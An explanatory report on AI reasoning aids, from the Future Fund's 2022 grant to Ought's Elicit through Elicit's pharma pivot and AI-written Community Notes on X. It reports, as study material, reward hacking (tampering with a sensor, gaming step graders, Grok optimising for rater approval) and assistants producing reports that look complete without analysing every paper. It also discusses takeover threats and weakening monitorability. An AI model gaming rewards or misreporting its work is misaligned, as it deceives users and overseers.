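# AI tools that help people think and reason better: the Future Fund's 2022 project idea and what followed

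## What did the Future Fund propose in 2022, and what did it pay for?

AI-based cognitive aids are software tools that help a person find and weigh evidence, forecast or decide, while leaving the judgment to that person. In February 2022 the Future Fund, a new philanthropic fund with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, included them in a public list of projects it wanted someone to build. Three months later it awarded $5 million to Ought, a small nonprofit laboratory that already had one such tool, Elicit, a research assistant that finds scientific papers and extracts evidence from them. The fund ended when FTX went bankrupt in November 2022.

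A road map that shows live traffic is an ordinary cognitive aid. The driver sees the jam on the bridge, remembers that the ferry is quicker on Sundays, and picks a route. Turn-by-turn navigation picks the route for her, and after a week of using it she may not know which way she came. Most people are happy to let a tool decide when they only want to get to the dentist. This is worse when they want to know whether a drug works, because then they need to notice when the tool is wrong. Whether a tool aids someone's judgement or replaces it also depends as much on the user as on the software. For example, an AI summary aids a researcher who checks it against the paper, but replaces her judgement if she pastes it in unread.

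Epistemics means how well a person, group or society forms accurate beliefs. For example, a jury that compares notes has better epistemics than one that follows its loudest member. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, applies the word to whole societies in *Project ideas*, a set of proposals. Its researchers suggest that AI could make thorough investigations cheap, and that people could come to trust an AI investigator's honesty more than they usually trust a human's. They add that this trust will in some cases require progress on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend. A customer-service system that raises its satisfaction scores by hiding the complaints form, for example, is misaligned.

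### The fund and its list

The Future Fund, part of the FTX Foundation, launched with a plan to give away at least $100 million in 2022 and, in principle, as much as $1 billion. Most of the foundation's money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, his colleagues at FTX and its sister trading firm Alameda Research, also made major contributions.

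The team had four members. Nick Beckstead, the chief executive, had come from Open Philanthropy, a large foundation. Will MacAskill is a philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good. The other two were Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ketan Ramakrishnan. Even the lower spending target came to $25 million per person in ten months. The team had no specialist officers for AI or any other field because they wanted to see how many good projects each field held before settling on any.

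The Future Fund treated 2022 as an experiment in ways to give money away quickly. It planned to publish project ideas, take applications from anyone, and give budgets to outside "regrantors", who could fund people the staff had never heard of. It also hoped to offer large prizes, and perhaps to recruit founders itself.

The list of project ideas was part of the first of these experiments and served as an open invitation to apply. Applicants had about three weeks, until 21 March, to propose a project from the list or one of their own. They could apply as a charity or a company and request any amount. On the application form, the fund asked how many dollars a year the project could productively use at its largest, which reflected its preference for projects that could grow to use tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

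The entries on the list were short descriptions rather than detailed specifications. The fund ran a one-week contest for additions to the list, at $5,000 an idea, and in the rules the Future Fund (2022) reproduced one existing entry as a model. It has a title ("Early detection center"), a subject label and a four-sentence paragraph. In that paragraph, the fund argues that new diseases spread before anyone finds them, that earlier detection would give more time to respond, and that existing systems mostly look for known germs. It then says it would like to see a system that samples wastewater or travellers and scans for anything dangerous. The entry includes no budget, timetable or test of success, so an applicant had to supply them.

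The Future Fund's Project Ideas Competition drew close to 1,000 submissions (Beckstead, 2022, *Awards for the Future Fund's Project Ideas Competition*). Its call for proposals drew over 1,700 applications, and by the middle of the year the fund had accepted 69 of them, worth about $27 million. The staff thought the results of the call were fine but no better. Reading the applications had taken a lot of their time, fewer founders than they had hoped came forward to start something new, and they estimated that their other activities produced more than twice as much value per hour.

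### The entry on cognitive aids

The Future Fund's list included "AI-based cognitive aids", meaning AI tools that help people reason and do research, with Elicit as the example. In closely related entries, the fund proposed prediction markets (where people bet on future events, so that the price serves as a forecast), standing panels to poll the best experts in every field, and an institute where good forecasters could make a career of forecasting. Other entries had little to do with reasoning, such as a plan to buy coal mines and retire them.

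A cognitive aid requires very little organisation of people, unlike an expert panel, which needs experts who will keep answering, or a prediction market, which needs traders and, in the United States, a regulator's permission. Once software that reads papers works, each extra user costs little. This would understandably appeal to a fund looking for projects that scale, but it also means that a tool with a subtle fault would spread the fault just as easily.

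At least one reader at the time thought the fund's purpose was narrower than improving thinking in general, and that it wanted research assistants because they would make work on AI safety go better. The reader asked why the same reasoning wouldn't apply to brain-computer interfaces, cleaner office air, drugs that sharpen attention and ordinary note-taking software, all of which might make a safety researcher more productive. In the reader's view, AI tools would deserve special treatment only if building them helped safety without also speeding up AI in general, and if they became more useful as AI became more powerful. The reader accepted the second condition but doubted the first. The doubt is fair, because a better research assistant would also help the researchers who are building more powerful AI.

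### Ought before the grant

Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former researcher at Stanford University's Computation and Cognition lab, had founded Ought some years before the list appeared, with a mission to "leverage machine learning to help people think". Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* (2018), which explains the foundation's first grant to the new organisation, includes that phrase and a fairly full account of what the money was for.

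Ought planned to study deliberation and amplification. Deliberation means thinking a question through. Amplification means organising many pieces of mental work, some done by people and some by machines, to produce a better answer than any one person or machine could give alone. The aim was a combined system that stays in line with human interests even when algorithms do far more of the work than they did in 2018. Stuhlmüller believed that people would ultimately use AI to deliberate and make wise decisions, and thought a concrete picture of this was worth having because others could criticise and improve it.

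Open Philanthropy said it funded Ought because it considered this line of research important and neglected, and because it liked the plan's flexibility. It also saw what it called minor indications that Ought was well run, such as a place in a Stanford start-up accelerator. A main reason for its confidence was that Paul Christiano, one of its technical advisers and a leading proponent of amplification, was excited about the work, and the foundation trusted his judgement. Christiano, whose ideas Ought meant to develop, was also giving it a grant of his own. None of this is improper, but it shows how small the circle of funders and advisers was. The foundation expected few academic papers from the grant and planned to judge Ought mostly on whether its research impressed the foundation's own staff and advisers.

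It evidently did, because two larger grants followed. The foundation described the research under these grants as factored cognition, which means splitting a hard question into small subtasks that different people or machines can do and check separately. Other donors in the same community gave smaller sums. The table lists the main philanthropic funding.

| Funder | When | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | May 2018 | $525,000 |
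| Open Philanthropy | 2019 | $1,000,000 over two years |
| Open Philanthropy | 2020 | $1,593,333 |
| Effective Altruism Funds | 2018 and 2019 | $60,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | by July 2022 | nearly $800,000 |
| Future Fund | May 2022 | $5,000,000 |
| Future of Life Institute | 2023 | $358,000 |

The totals up to 2022 come from EA Forum's *Ought*, a reference page on the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, and the three Open Philanthropy grants add up to the figure given there. For the last line, the Future of Life Institute's *Ought, Inc* (2023) is dated July 2023, while Longterm Wiki, a site that collects grant records, lists a grant of the same size under January. These are probably two records of one grant, so anyone adding up Ought's income should count it once.

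By 2022 Ought had moved from experiments on reasoning to a product, Elicit. The post *Elicit* explains that Ought had begun with literature reviews, mostly of empirical research, and would go on to other kinds of work and question. In the longer term, Ought thought language models, the AI systems that read and write text, could supply building blocks for mental work such as searching, extracting, classifying and summarising, just as programming languages supply them for exact computation. Users would combine the blocks to suit their own needs. Ought expected this to make researchers far more productive and accurate, and to help non-experts apply good research practice. It also wanted Elicit to demonstrate a way of building AI in which people supervise the steps of the reasoning and not just the result.

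### The $5 million

According to Longterm Wiki, the Future Fund made its award in May 2022 to help Ought build Elicit. The award was larger than the roughly $4 million that the three other funders on the EA Forum page had given in total over four years.

It was a big grant for the Future Fund too. By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, and 119 of them were for less than $50,000. AI accounted for 76 of the 262 and about $20 million. Ought received roughly a quarter of the AI money, and the other 75 averaged around $200,000.

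Ought's grant seems to have come from outside the open call, although the list and the call were meant to bring in projects the funders would otherwise have missed. The fund reported separately on applications from the open call, grants chosen by regrantors, and grants its own staff had initiated because they came across something they liked. Up to mid-June, the staff-initiated group included exactly one AI grant, worth about $5 million, which is almost certainly Ought's. If so, the staff already admired Elicit, and that led to both the grant and the entry on cognitive aids, rather than the entry leading the fund to Elicit.

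Readers had raised the general worry within days of the launch. One asked what the new fund would add to Open Philanthropy, and the fund replied that the two had very similar worldviews and that its work was "highly continuous" with the older foundation's. Another commenter warned that a small team judging many short proposals quickly would favour people and institutions it already knew. Ought, which Open Philanthropy had funded for four years, fits that prediction well. But the choice can be explained equally well by a lack of alternatives. Very few groups in early 2022 had a working research assistant built on language models and a stated interest in alignment, so a funder looking for one would have found Ought even without favouring groups it knew. Either way, the $5 million expanded existing work, so it is little evidence of whether publishing the idea caused anyone to build something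 new.

### FTX's collapse

In early November 2022, FTX customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and the exchange could not pay them. It filed for bankruptcy within days. The Future Fund was then running a contest, open until 23 December, with prizes from $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that would inform its basic assumptions about the future of AI. Beckstead, writing in a personal capacity, added a note to the announcement saying that the fund's team had resigned and that the prizes would very probably never be paid. By mid-December the fund's website, which had carried the list of ideas, was offline.

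Ought's award was six months old by then. It is unclear whether Ought received the whole $5 million. The EA Forum page lists the sum as money Ought "has received", and its editors last changed that page in July 2022, well before the trouble began. This is some evidence of full payment, but not strong evidence, because the editors relied on the Future Fund's own list of grants, which is not a record of payments. The list also changed over time. A reader noticed that a $470,000 grant to another charity, still on the fund's website on 31 August, was later missing, and asked what had happened.

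It is also unclear whether the FTX estate asked Ought for any of the $5 million. A bankrupt company's administrators can sometimes recover gifts that the company or its owners made before it failed, in order to repay creditors. The amount Elicit ultimately got from the Future Fund could therefore be anything up to the full award.

The following year, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, recommended $358,000 for Ought's general support. Elicit then split from Ought and became a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose written into its charter, and raised $9 million from investors.

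## Why would better thinking tools make advanced AI safer?

Ought and its supporters had two arguments. The first is that the people who build and govern AI will make fewer fatal mistakes if they understand its risks better. The second is that building a research assistant from steps people can check is a trial run for building much more powerful systems the same way. Either argument could be right while the other is wrong. For instance, a note-taking program could make every regulator wiser without teaching anyone how to train an AI.

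### Fewer mistakes about AI

In Forethought's *Project ideas*, Lukas Finnveden argues that hardly anyone wants a misaligned AI to seize power by force. If it happens anyway, the most likely reason is that somebody underestimated a real danger, for example by releasing a system they wrongly thought was safe. Cheap, trusted investigations by AI would prevent some of those mistakes. Researchers could also test whether the AI's methods work by training a model only on text from before a certain date, asking it what happened next, and counting how often it is right. This is hard to do with human experts because they already know what happened.

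Finnveden thinks the work is urgent because nobody knows whether AI will become good at advising on these dangers before or after it becomes able to cause them. Trust in AI also takes years to earn, and it may be easier to earn before people know which side its answers will favor. For example, two political parties might agree to give weight to an AI's estimate of what a higher minimum wage would do, but once the estimate was published, one of them would have a reason to call the method unreliable.

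The weakest premise is that people who know better will act better. A commenter on Ought's 2022 account of its plans pointed out that important actors rarely care enough about such risks, even ones that humanity can predict and plan for fairly well, such as pandemics. Ought replied that it was only giving its current guess and would change its plans if Elicit turned out to do more harm than good, which doesn't answer the objection. A company can believe that its next model is dangerous and build it anyway because a rival would otherwise build one first. Finnveden expects AI to help design treaties and monitoring systems, which might help in that case, but the benefit would then come much more from getting rivals to cooperate than from correcting anyone's beliefs.

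### Understanding has to outrun power

In an October 2025 talk, published as *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, Stuhlmüller asked whether people's ability to understand and steer the world can grow faster than their ability to do things in it, including destructive things. In his scenario, AI reaches roughly human level, takes over much of AI research, and becomes far more capable than people perhaps six to twelve months later. If good reasoning tools aren't well on their way into use by then, people may struggle to keep up.

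One tool Stuhlmüller has in mind would answer a question such as what would happen if California tried to secede with a set of possible paths, each with a probability and the evidence behind it. Another would label each social media account with how well its past claims have held up. He thinks people could build many of these tools with existing AI, and that getting anyone to use them may matter more than the technology. He told the audience that he didn't know whether it would all happen fast enough.

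In 2022, a reader of the Future Fund's entry questioned whether a tool that speeds up everyone equally would help. Stuhlmüller answered a similar question that year. He argued that if Elicit were useful enough to speed up AI development noticeably, it would also be very useful to safety researchers and would nudge the field towards systems that are easier to align. He said Ought would concentrate on helping safety research, and admitted that it was not yet doing this very well.

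To make advanced AI safer, a thinking tool has to help safety research considerably more than it helps AI development. Suppose, for illustration, that AI developers are eight years from a dangerous system and safety researchers are ten years from knowing how to control it. A tool that makes both groups work 25% faster cuts the eight years to 6.4 and the ten to eight. Safety researchers still finish too late, by 1.6 years instead of two, and legislators, who work no faster than before, have 1.6 fewer years to prepare.

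Finnveden offers a better reason to expect that. He prefers getting more use out of the abilities AI models already have to making the models more capable. A hostile AI could use its hidden abilities in a takeover whether or not anyone had found a good use for them, so it is safer to know about them and use them. Elicit in 2022 fits this approach fairly well, since it mostly arranged language models into a useful sequence. But a company that gets more out of its current model can also build the next one sooner.

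### The same abilities can persuade

An AI that is good at finding evidence and building arguments could also be good at convincing people of false claims. Finnveden expects AI to become much better than humans at persuasion if its abilities keep growing, partly because it will have had far more conversations than any person. He also worries about AI personal assistants that choose what their users read. People might ask an assistant to shield them from views they find repugnant, and then never discover that one of those views was correct.

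In a forum Q&A in August 2022, a reader suggested to Ought that "high-quality reasoning" was about as general as a skill can be, and that someone could use it to plan military robots. Ought replied that a reasoning tool would probably be less useful for this than specialised tools, and that it could monitor and restrict use. Another reader asked about confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports one's existing beliefs. Ought thought some people end up with one-sided evidence by accident, because good research is slow. To help them, its research tool Elicit searched for papers with different conclusions and didn't favour highly cited ones. Ought did not expect to stop people who wanted one-sided evidence, but thought better tools would make it easier for others to expose them.

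These are reasonable answers for a tool that searches scientific papers, but weaker ones for the general reasoning assistant that Ought hoped Elicit would become, because a good general reasoner would also be good at planning a propaganda campaign. As a more direct defence, Finnveden suggests training AI to spot arguments that are equally persuasive whether their conclusion is true or false. For example, a glowing story about one patient can make a useless drug seem as effective as a good one. He would also like laws against the worst uses, though he isn't sure what they should contain.

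### Checking the reasoning as well as the result

In its 2022 post *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Ought argued for building AI systems from reasoning steps that people can understand and check. It called these systems process-based, as opposed to outcome-based systems, which developers train end to end on whether their final results score well. An outcome-based business adviser would learn from which past decisions made money, while a process-based one would learn to suggest decisions that a careful supervisor would approve beforehand. Engineers had process-based reasons to expect the James Webb Space Telescope to work. They had no earlier launches of it to learn from, but they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding it.

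For many important questions, outcome data barely exist. Developers would have to wait 30 years to train an AI on whether its 30-year forecasts come true, but they can find out within minutes whether a video keeps people watching. Ought feared that AI would therefore become good at holding attention and winning short arguments well before it became good at policy or alignment research.

Ought also thought that powerful systems would game whatever measure their developers chose. If a system is rewarded when a sensor reports clean air, cleaning the air and tampering with the sensor both earn the reward, and training will favour whichever is easier. With much more capable systems, the equivalent of tampering could include corrupting institutions or taking control from people. Ought hoped to reduce this danger by building systems in which people understood each part's job and had good reason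 to believe the part did it.

The post adds that either approach could become hard to leave once developers adopt it, though this is much more true of training on outcomes. Developers can almost always raise a single score by training all the parts of a system together, but then the parts lose their separate roles. A part that once found relevant paragraphs might start passing on whatever raises the final score. Ought suggested that a process-based system could protect itself by evaluating proposed changes and rejecting any that blurred a part's role. A commenter asked why a company would keep this safeguard if removing it improved the product's score, and thought separate parts were more likely to survive because they save money, as when makers of different robots share one vision system. This seems right, and it means that safety would depend on whether keeping the parts separate saved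 money.

Ought wanted Elicit to be an "existence proof" that the process-based approach could compete, so that other developers would copy it out of self-interest. This is also the best answer to the reader who asked why brain-computer interfaces and better note-taking software didn't deserve the same support. They might help a safety researcher just as much, but building them wouldn't test a safer way to build AI. The reader has a good case if the tools are judged only by how much they help people. AI tools improve as AI improves, but the reader thought brain-computer interfaces probably would too.

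### One question, split into steps

A process-based system depends on factored cognition, the splitting of hard questions into small, checkable tasks. Ought's own example was a person deciding whether to take iron supplements. Suppose that she is often tired but not anaemic. The work might go like this:

1. Split her question into subquestions. Does iron reduce tiredness in people who aren't anaemic? By how much, and with what side effects?
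2. Search for papers on each subquestion, and keep those that studied people like her.
3. Extract the dose, the number of participants and the result from each paper.
4. Appraise each study. Did the researchers assign people to groups at random, and did the participants know who was getting iron?
5. Combine the studies that pass into an answer. If none pass, loosen the question and search again.

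The system can split each step further. To find out whether a trial was "double-blind", meaning that neither participants nor researchers knew who got the treatment, it can first find out whether there was a placebo by checking each paragraph for a mention of one. A person can verify the answer for a paragraph in seconds by reading it.

The drawback of splitting a question into steps is that errors add up. If each of five steps is right 95% of the time, the errors are independent and nothing later corrects them, the chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

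Now suppose someone checks every step, and catches and fixes four out of five errors. Each step is then wrong only 1% of the time, and the chance that all five are right rises to 0.99⁵, or about 95%. If she catches only half the errors, the chance is about 88%. Checking only the final answer would help much less, because she would already need to know whether iron works. Even if she could tell the answer was wrong, she wouldn't know which step to fix.

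Machines can do some of this checking. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved a version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, in more than a million steps without a mistake. A system with a 1% error rate per step would be expected to fail after about 100 steps. The researchers split the puzzle into the smallest possible tasks, had several AI agents vote on each one, and threw out answers that showed signs of being unreliable. But each move in the puzzle has a definite right answer, and there often isn't one when deciding whether a trial's flaws are serious enough to disregard it. Voting also helps less when all the agents misread a paper in the same way.

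Ought tested step-by-step checking on real papers. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) began with Elicit's existing method, which picked the most relevant paragraph of a paper and answered from it. This method correctly identified whether a trial had used a placebo in 71% of 48 trials. All 14 failures were trials that had used a placebo, and the search step had missed the passage that said so most clearly. The team therefore had the system ask about every paragraph and combine the answers, and accuracy rose to 98%. Accuracy at describing the placebo rose from 25% to 65%, though this was measured on only 20 trials.

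The same paper also reports weaker results. A simple search for words such as "placebo" was right 94% of the time on the yes-or-no question, only about two trials worse than the elaborate method, though it was nearly useless for describing the placebo. The original method scored 53% and the improved one 70% on a harder question about how well participants had kept to their treatment. Giving the original method perfectly chosen passages raised its score only to 77%, so much of the remaining error came from misreading the right text. Reppert and colleagues also cite earlier work in which language models that answered every subquestion correctly still got the overall question wrong about 40% of the time, so combining the answers can fail too.

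Some critics doubt that factored cognition can work in general. They agree that people can split some problems very well, as production lines show, but argue that a plan for alignment would have to split every part of the problem, and that one part that can't be split could ruin the plan. A literature review is an unusually easy test because researchers already do it in stages.

### How the bet on process has fared

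Early results were fairly favourable to process-based training. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind compared it with training on final answers, using school maths problems. The two approaches produced about equally accurate final answers. But among problems answered correctly, the working contained a mistake 12.4% of the time for the best model trained directly on final answers, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method. The ratings behind these figures were noisy. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) then reported that, on harder problems and with much more feedback on individual steps, process-based training produced better final answers too.

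Reppert and colleagues were still worried, and predicted in January 2023 that outcome-based training would "eventually crush" process-based training on performance unless someone built better infrastructure for the process-based approach. This has largely happened. Since 2024, developers have trained leading models heavily on outcomes, and the Chinese company DeepSeek described one case in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It rewarded an early version for correct final answers and a set format, but did not constrain the reasoning. During training, the model's score on a demanding American maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek suspected that human ways of reasoning would hold the model back, which is close to the opposite of Ought's view.

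The reasoning of DeepSeek's model was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one language, which made the reasoning more readable but the model slightly less accurate. A company under more competitive pressure might not accept that loss of accuracy.

DeepSeek had also tried rewarding individual steps. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) says it stopped because, in general reasoning, it is hard to define a step or tell whether one is correct, and because using a model to grade steps invites reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the developers wanted. This is a problem for Ought's case for process, which was partly that it would prevent gaming, because a model can also game the scores another AI gives its steps.

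But DeepSeek's success came mainly in maths, code and similar subjects, where a computer can check the answer. For tasks without a checkable answer, DeepSeek used a model of human preferences, and only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of training, because using the model for longer could lead to reward hacking. This supports Ought's warning about outcome measures that only approximate what people want. It also doesn't show how to train an AI to make 30-year forecasts.

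Some researchers are still trying to make the process approach work. In *MONA* (2025), an AI agent learns from the immediate reward for each action plus an overseer's judgement of whether the action will be useful later. It gets no extra reward if an action the overseer couldn't understand later proves useful, so training gives it little reason to develop a hidden plan. It can still exploit flaws in the reward within a single step, but that is easier to deal with. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) notes that the protection may weaken as the overseer's approval comes to depend on results, until the method becomes ordinary outcome-based training.

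Several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Ought hoped other developers would copy its approach because it worked better, but they mostly haven't done so for the most capable models. An AI research assistant can still show its users each step, but this does little to change how other companies train the models it uses. The case for supporting it more than good note-taking software now depends mainly on how much it improves people's thinking.

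## What has been built since 2022, and where does it stand in 2026?

Elicit was a project of the nonprofit Ought when the Future Fund gave Ought $5 million for it. It became a separate company in September 2023, with $9 million from investors, and raised another $22 million in February 2025 to expand beyond academia. Other groups have since built cognitive aids. The most widely seen are probably the AI programs that now write more than half of the fact-checking notes readers see on the social network X.

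### From academics to drug companies

Academics and other individuals are still Elicit's largest group of users, but its business plan now centres on pharmaceutical companies. Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* (2026), an excerpt from an April update to investors, explains why. The company wants to improve high-stakes decisions in general, including those about AI, but it can't start with problems that bring in little revenue. So it looked for paying customers whose problems resemble the ones it eventually wants to work on.

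The best match it found was health economics. Health economists at a drug company estimate how much harm a disease does and whether a new drug is worth its price. They combine evidence from trials, indirect comparisons with other treatments, and insurance and health records. Nobody can look up the right answer afterwards, and a lot of money depends on their estimates.

Elicit admits this work is partly persuasion, because the drug company wants health authorities to pay for its product. It hopes to help regulators too, so that each side forces the other to reason better. That seems optimistic, since a company about to launch a drug usually has more to spend on such a tool than the agency reviewing it. Elicit also concedes that health economics isn't the most useful field for managing the arrival of advanced AI. It plans to move into policy and government later, and expects the move to be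 expensive.

In April, Elicit had agreements with about 30% of the 20 largest pharmaceutical companies. The Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning*, a 2026 podcast interview with the founders, gives a figure of seven of the top 20 life-science companies. Jungwon Byun, Elicit's co-founder, said in the interview that this work was most concentrated in early research, such as ranking possible drug targets, and that Elicit also worked with late-stage, commercial and medical teams. Elicit's *AI for pharmaceutical research* advertises "over 5 million researchers", which could easily include people who tried it once. The investor excerpt has no revenue or profit figures, so it is hard to tell how long the $31 million from the two funding rounds will last.

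### How Elicit answers a question

Suppose a researcher asks how much illness antibiotic-resistant infections cause, which is a typical question for Elicit's biomedical users. The process goes roughly like this:

1. Elicit asks her to clarify the question. She might want deaths or days in hospital, and she might want only government statistics or any published study.
2. It writes a plan that she can read, covering where to search, what to extract and how to group the results.
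3. It searches. In its log of product updates, Elicit (2026) puts its index at 138 million papers and 545,000 clinical trials, which it can search by meaning or by exact keyword.
4. It screens each result against her criteria and drops the studies that don't fit.
5. It extracts the same facts from every remaining study into a table, for example the country, the year and the number of deaths.
6. It writes up the answer with citations. When she clicks on a number, she sees the sentence in the paper that it came from.

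The quotations let readers quickly check what is in the table, but they don't help with a paper that the search missed, because it has no quotation to click on.

Elicit has expanded the sources this process can use and the outputs it can produce. In December 2025 it added research agents, AI systems that choose their own next steps, because many customers also needed regulatory filings and company announcements. In May 2026 it adapted its systematic reviews to PRISMA 2020, the standard checklist for reporting how a review found and selected its studies. Its Research Agent, launched in August, also produces slide decks and data analyses and can work from a customer's private files.

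Since September, users have also been able to schedule the agent to look for new evidence every week, update a document and email them a summary. This is convenient, but it also makes it easier to follow the agent without thinking for themselves. Although the citations are still there, people who get a weekly summary may gradually stop opening them.

### Elicit beside ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic added research modes to their general assistants between December 2024 and April 2025. These modes search many sources and write a report with references, which is much of what people had used Elicit for.

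In the interview, Stuhlmüller used a small test to illustrate what he thinks is still missing. His team asked Claude, ChatGPT and Elicit to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of one type of cancer drug, then asked how many they had analysed. Claude and ChatGPT said they hadn't analysed all of them. He blames their training, which rewards a report that looks good whether or not the work was done. This is one anecdote from a competitor, but it matches the worry about outcome-based training that led Ought to build Elicit.

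Elicit addresses this problem by having ordinary software handle the repetition instead of the language model. Its agent writes a short program in a special-purpose programming language, with instructions such as "screen all these papers, then extract these facts from each". The software then runs the program, so the 9,999th document goes through the same steps as the fifth. This prevents the model from skipping papers unnoticed, though it can still misread them.

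This matters a great deal to someone who needs every relevant study on a drug's side effects, but much less to someone who wants a quick overview of a topic. Byun said that in lighter uses Elicit was mostly trying to match the general assistants. Stuhlmüller said Anthropic had recently launched a workflow feature with similar properties, so Elicit's advantage may not last.

Elicit also claims to give better advice. On a benchmark it designed, its agent raised 76.7% of the key considerations in drug-company decisions, compared with 68.8% for Claude Opus 5 Max. But Elicit wrote that models "are trained on" this benchmark. If that is literally true, the comparison is very weak evidence that its advice is better.

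Elicit competes with general assistants, but it also runs on other companies' models, so it improves when they do, and it offers its search inside Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. It could become a specialist component that general assistants call when a user needs a proper review. That might be a good business, although Elicit's suppliers could build the same component themselves.

### AI-written Community Notes

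Community Notes is X's system for adding context to misleading posts. Volunteers write notes and rate other people's, and X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. The scoring model, which De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, reran on X's data, works approximately like this:

predicted rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

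Suppose 90 right-leaning raters call a note helpful and 10 left-leaning raters call it unhelpful. In a simple vote, the note would get 90%. The model attributes the split to the note's slant and estimates that a rater halfway between the two sides would be about 50% likely to call it helpful. It also pulls scores towards zero when there is little evidence, so in practice a note needs at least ten ratings to appear.

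Finding sources for a Community Note is work that few people want to do, and many of a post's readers never see a note that arrives late. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) therefore proposed that both AI and people write notes while people continue to rate them. Human writers would still be valuable for covering breaking news and niche subjects, and for noticing what the AI missed. X began admitting AI writers that September.

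Anyone can build a note writer, but it must first pass automatic checks on 50 trial notes, such as whether their links work. After that, its daily limit depends on its hit rate, which is the number of helpful notes minus the number of unhelpful ones, divided by the number of its notes with enough ratings to count. A writer with a 10% hit rate may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500.

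The largest AI writer is X's own Community Writer. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. Miller and colleagues run Community Notes, so they are reporting on their own product, although they have released the writer's code.

The Community Writer starts with posts that users have flagged by requesting a note or by asking X's chatbot, Grok, whether the post is true. One model predicts which posts are likely to get a helpful note. Two versions of Grok then search the web and X and draft notes. Other models reject drafts that repeat past mistakes or whose sources don't match the picture in the post. After a note goes up, the software checks its ratings every minute and deletes it if it looks likely to fail, so that volunteers don't waste time on it.

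Over four weeks in June 2026, the widest feed contained about 683,000 posts. The first model kept 117,000 of them, Grok drafted notes on 77,000, and the filters let through notes on 9,000. Raters found notes on 946 posts helpful.

Even so, the Community Writer wrote 52% of the notes X showed that month and used only 22% of the volunteers' ratings. Across all writers, the number of helpful notes per day rose 86% in the year after AI writers arrived.

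AI writers have also become faster at proposing notes. When Li and Bakker ran an independent AI writer the previous winter (*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, 2026), people had usually written their notes first, because X released posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them. By June, X was releasing posts after fewer flags, and the Community Writer was first on 60% of the posts where it and another writer both proposed a note.

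Among posts with a helpful note in June, 42% had no note by a person and 30% had none by an AI. Miller and colleagues think people saw the AI's note, liked it and felt no need to write another. Some volunteers may also have given up because the AI keeps writing its notes before they do. The large rise in the total suggests that AI has mostly added notes rather than replaced human ones, but if the best human writers leave, the system will lose the people who are good at breaking news.

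A deeper concern is that X trained one version of Grok on what raters had previously found helpful. The AI is learning to write notes that people on both sides accept. Accuracy helps a note gain acceptance, but the two aren't the same, and acceptance is the kind of approximate measure that Ought warned about. The human raters are supposed to catch errors, but the AI has learned to win their approval.

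In February 2026 X also introduced Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to volunteers' suggestions. De and colleagues studied these notes on 10,600 posts. Grok was most likely to adopt factual corrections and extra context, and rarely adopted opinions about whether a post deserved a note. The feedback made notes more helpful, but Collaborative Notes reached the public less often than notes written by people or AI alone, largely because too few volunteers rated them.

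AI has made notes easy to write, so there are now too few people to judge them. Stuhlmüller suggested in his 2025 talk that AI could do the voting as well, which would allow a note on every post. It would also take the decision away from human voters, which X has so far not done.

### A second round of philanthropy

After FTX collapsed, other funders supported smaller parts of the idea. The Future of Life Foundation, an incubator distinct from the Future of Life Institute, ran a 12-week *AI for Human Reasoning Fellowship* from 14 July to 3 October 2025. It offered stipends of $25,000 to $50,000, so the Future Fund's $5 million would have covered stipends for 100 to 200 fellows. Fellows were to build prototypes and show them to possible funders, and the foundation hoped that some prototypes would grow into new organisations. It is unclear how many have.

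In 2025, the Cosmos Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI and philosophy, and FIRE, an American free-speech group, also announced $1 million in grants for AI that supports truth-seeking.

Open Philanthropy, Ought's main early backer, then invited proposals for grants of $100,000 to $1 million, for projects lasting six months to two years. The call was open until at least 30 January 2026 and finally closed after 6 February. It covered two areas:

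- **AI for forecasting** meant models that estimate the chance of events for which there is no large, neat dataset, such as a change of government, or that explain the reasoning behind a forecast.
- **AI for sound reasoning** meant tests of whether models are truthful and consistent, and tools such as fact-checkers and argument analysers.

This invitation was much more specific than the Future Fund's four-sentence entries. A two-year project funded under it would still be running in early 2028, so it is too soon to judge the results.

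Stuhlmüller's talk, published by Elicit, shows some of what people in this field were building in late 2025. One project, Decision Mate, uses AI as a mediator. The AI talks to each member of a group separately, passes relevant information between them and looks for a decision they can all accept, so the loudest person has less of an advantage.

Another project tries to scale up scenario planning. A think tank studying the future of Kenya might list social, technological and economic factors, split each into parts, and ask how important each part is, how likely it is to change and which way it would push events. Three factors with ten parts each and three questions per part make 90 judgements, and a human team will probably make only the first 20 carefully. An AI can give all 90 the same attention and cite evidence for each.

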